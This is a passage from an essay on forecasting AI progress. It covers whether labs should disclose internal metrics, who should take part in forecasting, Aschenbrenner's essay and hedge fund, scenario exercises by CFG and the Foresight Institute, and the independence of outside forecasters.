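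### The case against disclosure

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

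This is a good argument for keeping training methods secret. It also applies to failures, since a competitor that learns an expensive approach does not work can use its computing power for something else. A forecaster who wants both accurate dates and slow AI development faces a conflict, because publishing the evidence could bring those dates forward.

The risk of helping rivals is a much weaker argument for withholding overall results than for withholding methods. A rival that learns Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before can infer that something is working, and may invest more, but it won't learn how to copy it. Anthropic evidently considered this risk acceptable, since it allowed METR to publish the estimate.

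Wider access also creates security risks. Each evaluator with a company laptop is another person thieves could target, and a small non-profit may be easier to attack than a large company. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Another obstacle, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that the first laboratory to share information puts itself at a disadvantage. It may give competitors useful hints, and an alarming figure may bring it regulatory attention or bad publicity that similar companies escape by staying silent. They suggest an industry agreement or a government arrangement for sharing information. The standard format they want would also help forecasters, who cannot compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's ratio of agent to human workdays.

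The simplest partial remedy is to delay publication. A figure for research compute published six months late is of little use to a competitor planning its next training run, but it still helps someone forecasting 2030. Delay does more harm to forecasts for the next few months. A laboratory could also make progress look slower by gradually lengthening the delay, which a fixed publication date would prevent.

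Publishing only combined figures is of limited use because so few companies are involved. If two laboratories published their combined research compute, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. With five contributors, each would learn only the total for the other four, but forecasters still could not see the differences between companies, which can matter a lot when one is far ahead.

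The best way to disclose information depends on what it is. Each laboratory could publish its best internal model's score on an index such as Epoch's every three months, without describing how it built the model. OpenAI recently took a step in this direction by releasing data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. An embedded evaluator could check research uplift and the share of compute used for research, then publish a range for each. Failed approaches are the hardest to disclose. A laboratory might describe them after a year or two, when rivals have probably discovered the same thing. Until then, an evaluator could say whether it had seen evidence that a widely expected method was not working.

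## Deciding who should take part in forecasting AI

Wider disclosure would mainly help the people who already forecast AI, most of whom are researchers, technology workers and enthusiasts. People who want to widen this group usually argue that more varied participants would make forecasts more accurate, and that everyone AI will affect has a right to help decide which futures to consider. These claims need separate arguments, because people don't have to be good at estimating probabilities to have a right to a say in AI policy, and being good at it gives them no special authority over what kind of future others should want.

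### Whether more people make a forecast more accurate

The main argument for wide participation is that people with different backgrounds make different mistakes, so averaging their forecasts cancels out some of the error. Suppose the laboratories' combined revenue next year turns out to be $100 billion. Four people from different fields forecast 70, 90, 110 and 130. They miss by 20 on average, but the average of their forecasts is exactly right. Four people who work in the same field and read the same analysts forecast 70, 75, 80 and 85. Individually they are almost as accurate, missing by 22.5 on average, but they all guessed too low, so the average of their forecasts, 77.5, also misses by 22.5.

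If an economist who forecasts 140, further off than anyone else, joins the like-minded group, its average rises to 90 and its error falls from 22.5 to 10. If the same economist joins the varied group, its average rises to 108 and its error grows from 0 to 8. Before the outcome is known, it is hard to tell which kind of group one has, and so whether the economist's forecast will help. Taking the median protects against wild guesses but loses most of the benefit to the like-minded group, whose median would rise only to 80. If several economists take part, taking each group's median before averaging, as with experts and superforecasters, keeps more of that benefit.

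People from other fields may also know of obstacles that AI researchers overlook. Historians of technology know that American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Sarma and colleagues point out that an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 and a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 could therefore both be right. They want historians of technology, econometricians and cognitive scientists to take part in AI forecasting, partly to challenge assumptions that current forecasters share.

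The benefit of including people from different fields is uncertain. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, economists and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts as computer scientists and industry staff, perhaps because they relied on what they had read about AI instead of on their own fields. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) suggests asking people only about what they know directly. A machine-learning researcher would describe the limits of the methods they use, and a psychologist would name human abilities that machines still lack.

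Cremer and Whittlestone also argue that people who use a technology have relevant expertise and often learn the technical background quickly. This is plausible for questions about adoption, where a nurse may know better than a programmer why a hospital would abandon a new system. But the research they cite is about public involvement in technology generally and does not show that members of the public can forecast AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, educated members of the public did far worse than experts and superforecasters.

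### The case for a small, informed group

The opposite view is that adding people mostly adds noise, and that a few well-informed people see what everyone else misses. In *Situational Awareness*, the best-known version of this argument, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) claimed that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was about to happen. Others had called them crazy a few years earlier, but they had "trusted the trendlines" and so predicted the recent advances correctly. He admitted they might still be wrong about the next few years.

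His own forecast also extended trends. He estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold each and tenfold together. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

Aschenbrenner wrote that he had used only public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. If so, the group's advantage came more from taking public data seriously than from knowing secrets. An outsider can get much of that advantage by extending the same trends, without joining the group or accepting its other opinions.

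The group does seem to have predicted the speed of AI progress better than most people, and superforecasters and the public have repeatedly underestimated it. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the dated forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response he had expected from governments. Forecasters who know a lot about chips may therefore need help from experts on government.

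The claim that only a few people understand AI progress is also hard to challenge, because its defenders can dismiss any critic as someone who doesn't understand it. Other small groups have been just as confident and been wrong.

### Who gets a say in what to forecast

The legitimacy argument for involving more people in forecasting holds even if their involvement does not make forecasts more accurate. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that a small group of powerful people with a narrow perspective largely determines how AI affects everyone else. They object to treating the future as inevitable, since developers, governments and the public all help to shape it. On this view, people who will live with AI's effects should help decide which possibilities deserve attention.

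Choosing what to measure is an important part of forecasting. The AI Digest survey for 2025 had no questions about wages or jobs, which was reasonable for a survey about AI progress. But if most forecasts have the same gap, officials will know much more about how well AI writes software than about what happens to people who used to write it.

Elected governments have to make the final decisions, but they can respond early only to outcomes that someone is tracking. This is a reason to give the public a role in forecasting, even though it already has a say through those governments. However, AI may affect nearly everyone, and no panel can represent them all. The organisers of any exercise therefore have considerable power over its results, and should at least explain how they chose the participants.

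### When a forecast changes the outcome

The legitimacy case is stronger if forecasts help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its plans, and companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress could attract money and talent that speed it up, and pessimistic ones could reduce investment.

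The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* reports that Aschenbrenner's essay gained traction among investors, researchers and policymakers in Silicon Valley and Washington. Nobody can say how much the essay changed what they did, because many of them already expected rapid progress.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict, which makes them hard to score. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 40% chance if nobody takes precautions, and every 10 percentage points in the published forecast lead people to take precautions that lower the chance by 6 points. A forecaster who publishes 40% reduces the true chance to 16% and will probably look alarmist. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 25%, because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25, but publishing it leaves the chance of an accident at 25% instead of 16%.

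The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing conditional forecasts of 40% if nobody acts and 16% if laboratories take a specified set of precautions. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, because officials cannot tell from a single probability what difference their own decisions would make. Choosing which policies to compare is partly political, so forecasters should not do it alone.

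### Warning signs that experts find and the public debates

Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a way to combine expert knowledge with public participation. In their proposal, experts look for early warning signs of a major change in AI, which they call "canaries" after the birds miners used to detect bad air. When a sign appears, the public discusses what to do while there is still time to influence events.

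To find early signs of an event, such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers first ask experts to name milestones on the way to it. The experts then draw a diagram with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. A milestone with arrows to many others is a canary, an early sign that several other abilities might soon follow. For AI that can run a research project, better long-term memory would be a canary if the experts thought it would help with planning, noticing mistakes and choosing the next experiment.

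The diagram helps explain why experts disagree, which a survey that reports only a median date does not. Two people who forecast very different dates can compare their arrows and find the one they dispute. Cremer and Whittlestone would include philosophers, developmental psychologists and specialists in animal cognition as well as computer scientists, partly because some of them know the order in which abilities develop in animals.

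Cremer and Whittlestone point to existing methods for involving the public, such as citizens' juries, deliberative polls and scenario exercises. They distinguish real participation from consultations that merely help to legitimise a technology someone has already decided to build. Their method was a prototype, which they illustrated with two examples: harm that language models could do to political systems, and progress towards human-level AI.

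Speed is a greater difficulty now than in 2021. If a citizens' jury takes six months and time horizons double every four months, AI will be able to complete tasks almost three times as long by the time the jury reports. The public could save time by deliberating and agreeing on a response before a warning sign appears. They should also help choose which event the experts try to anticipate, because the experts may otherwise build a good warning system for an event that few other people care about.

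### Two scenario exercises

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Its staff listed 25 factors that could shape AI's development, selected nine, and treated each as either happening or not, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations. They discarded those they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and asked 20 experts from academia, civil society and government for comments. CFG excluded people with direct industry ties, and its expert group included no members of the public chosen to represent those affected.

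The final scenarios fall into five families, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid takeoff. CFG had assumed that an AI arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict, but some expert reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so CFG published both endings. It gave no probabilities because it wanted policymakers to consider each possibility instead of asking which was most likely.

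Different participants might have made different choices at the start. A trade unionist might have questioned CFG's decision to leave job loss out of its nine factors. CFG classified it as a consequence of other factors, although the scenarios do discuss economic effects. CFG's staff also ruled out an arms race without AI that can automate AI research, because they thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as a national security priority, an assumption a diplomat might have questioned.

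In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, published two scenarios, one in which powerful AI tools have limited ability to act on their own and another in which decentralised development favours defensive technologies. *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios with AI* (elteerkers, 2025) reports that two writers developed the scenarios through interviews with and feedback from 26 named contributors, including staff of Anthropic, Google and DeepMind. Anyone could then answer related questions on Metaculus, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments.

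Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred the future with limited AI tools, at least in the near term. A commenter found this surprising because only one of 39 people in his own poll on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. The two results may not conflict, because his poll implied a permanent ban, while the experts seem to have had a temporary arrangement in mind. Both groups were unusually interested in AI, so neither result shows what the public wants.

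Neither organisation appears to have tested whether its exercise improved anyone's forecasts or decisions. CFG's scenarios have no probabilities to score, and an extra ending shows that the experts influenced the product but doesn't show that they made it more accurate. Organisers could test the effect on forecasts fairly by giving the scenarios to a random half of a forecasting panel, asking the whole panel the same questions, and comparing the two halves' scores when the questions resolve. To test the effect on decisions, they could ask two similar groups of officials to prepare for the same event, one with the scenarios and one without, and have independent judges compare the plans. Until someone runs such tests, the best reason to hold these exercises is that they make people consider possibilities they had overlooked.

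### How independent outsiders are

Outside forecasters often know and fund one another, so excluding laboratory staff does not make a group independent. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland advised CFG, which also used their *AI 2027* to set upper limits on its estimates of computing power. Tom Davidson, who also advised CFG, built a model of how AI could speed up its own development. That model and an influential earlier one by Ajeya Cotra both came from Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. Sarma and colleagues discuss both models and thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of forecasts of rapid progress, so these connections include people who disagree.

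Several reports that rely on the same few people do not independently confirm one another, although sharing friends or a funder does not make forecasters wrong. Funders can also affect which views get published without pressing anyone to change a forecast, because an organisation worried about AI risk has little reason to keep paying for forecasts that AI will progress slowly and be harmless.

Commercial interests are easier to identify. In 2024, the year his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. Buchwald (2026) reports in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* that the fund's premise was that AI would be the dominant driver of global market returns over the next decade. The fund bought a stake in Anthropic, and other investors studied its filings to help them decide what to buy next. Someone in this position can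 profit when other people adopt his forecast. He can also lose a great deal if the forecast is wrong, so he has a stronger reason to be accurate than most essayists do.

The fund's results are weak evidence of whether Aschenbrenner's forecast was right. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that the fund peaked at $45 billion and had returned 439% in the first half of 2026. Days after Aschenbrenner reported that return, falling AI shares and heavy borrowing forced the fund to sell nearly all its public shares. The Decoder blames the borrowing, since companies were still building the chips and data centres he had predicted. He kept his private holdings, including the stake in Anthropic, and by November he was exploring plans to rebuild the fund, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

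Outside forecasters should declare their financial interests in AI forecasts, even though laboratory leaders have larger ones. A published forecast should list who paid for it, what relevant investments the forecasters hold, where they used to work and who commented on drafts. Readers can then judge whether two forecasts that agree are independent evidence.

### The argument that outsiders are essential

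In 2026 some people in the AI safety community argued that outsiders are key to making the transition to advanced AI go well. They worried that a small group at a laboratory, working fast and under commercial pressure, could sincerely conclude from flimsy evidence that its AI was safe. Laboratory staff have more reason to make claims they can defend if they expect outsiders to examine them.

Governments that want to regulate AI closely will also need people with no stake in a laboratory to audit models and check companies' statements. Employees are poorly placed to do this publicly because they may own shares in their employer and have signed confidentiality agreements. Outside forecasts and measurements can also give officials and voters a clearer idea of what is coming, which puts pressure on the laboratories.

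Outside critics have corrected forecasts, which supports part of this argument. Their corrections show that outsiders can improve published work, but not that they can change what a laboratory does. Laboratory staff also have better models, more computing power and unpublished results, so outsiders may fall further behind as AI does more of the research. The most important decisions could come during a few months when only people inside the laboratories have the information and authority to act.

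Outsiders are also less neutral than the argument requires. Many depend on the laboratories for access and have friends who work there, and outsiders have a reason to want to believe they are indispensable. Laboratory staff may also stop listening to people who don't know their secrets, because they wonder whether those people would give the same advice if they knew more.

### Matching people to tasks

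Suppose a city government wants to know how AI will affect the city's call centres. Workers, managers and residents should help choose what to forecast. They may care less about total jobs than about openings for beginners, or whether customers can still speak to a person. Someone who knows how to write resolvable questions can then ask, for example, whether official statistics will show at least 20% fewer call-centre jobs in the city at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2026.

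The probability should come from people with good forecasting records, experts on AI and the local economy, and extrapolation of the current trend. Call-centre staff can supply facts that these forecasters lack, such as how many calls the newest system has to pass to a human. No good evidence supports including everyone's probabilities in the average, but anyone who builds a good forecasting record should join the forecasters, whatever their job.

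The critics should include someone who can check the calculations, someone who knows the industry and at least one person who expects a different answer. They should not depend financially on the forecasters or on the company selling the AI system. The company's employees can still correct factual mistakes, as long as the forecasters disclose who those employees are.

If the forecast is 30%, the city still has to decide whether to pay for retraining now. Forecasters can estimate how many people the retraining would help and what would happen without it. They have no special expertise in judging whether the retraining is worth more than repairing a school, so residents and their elected council should decide.
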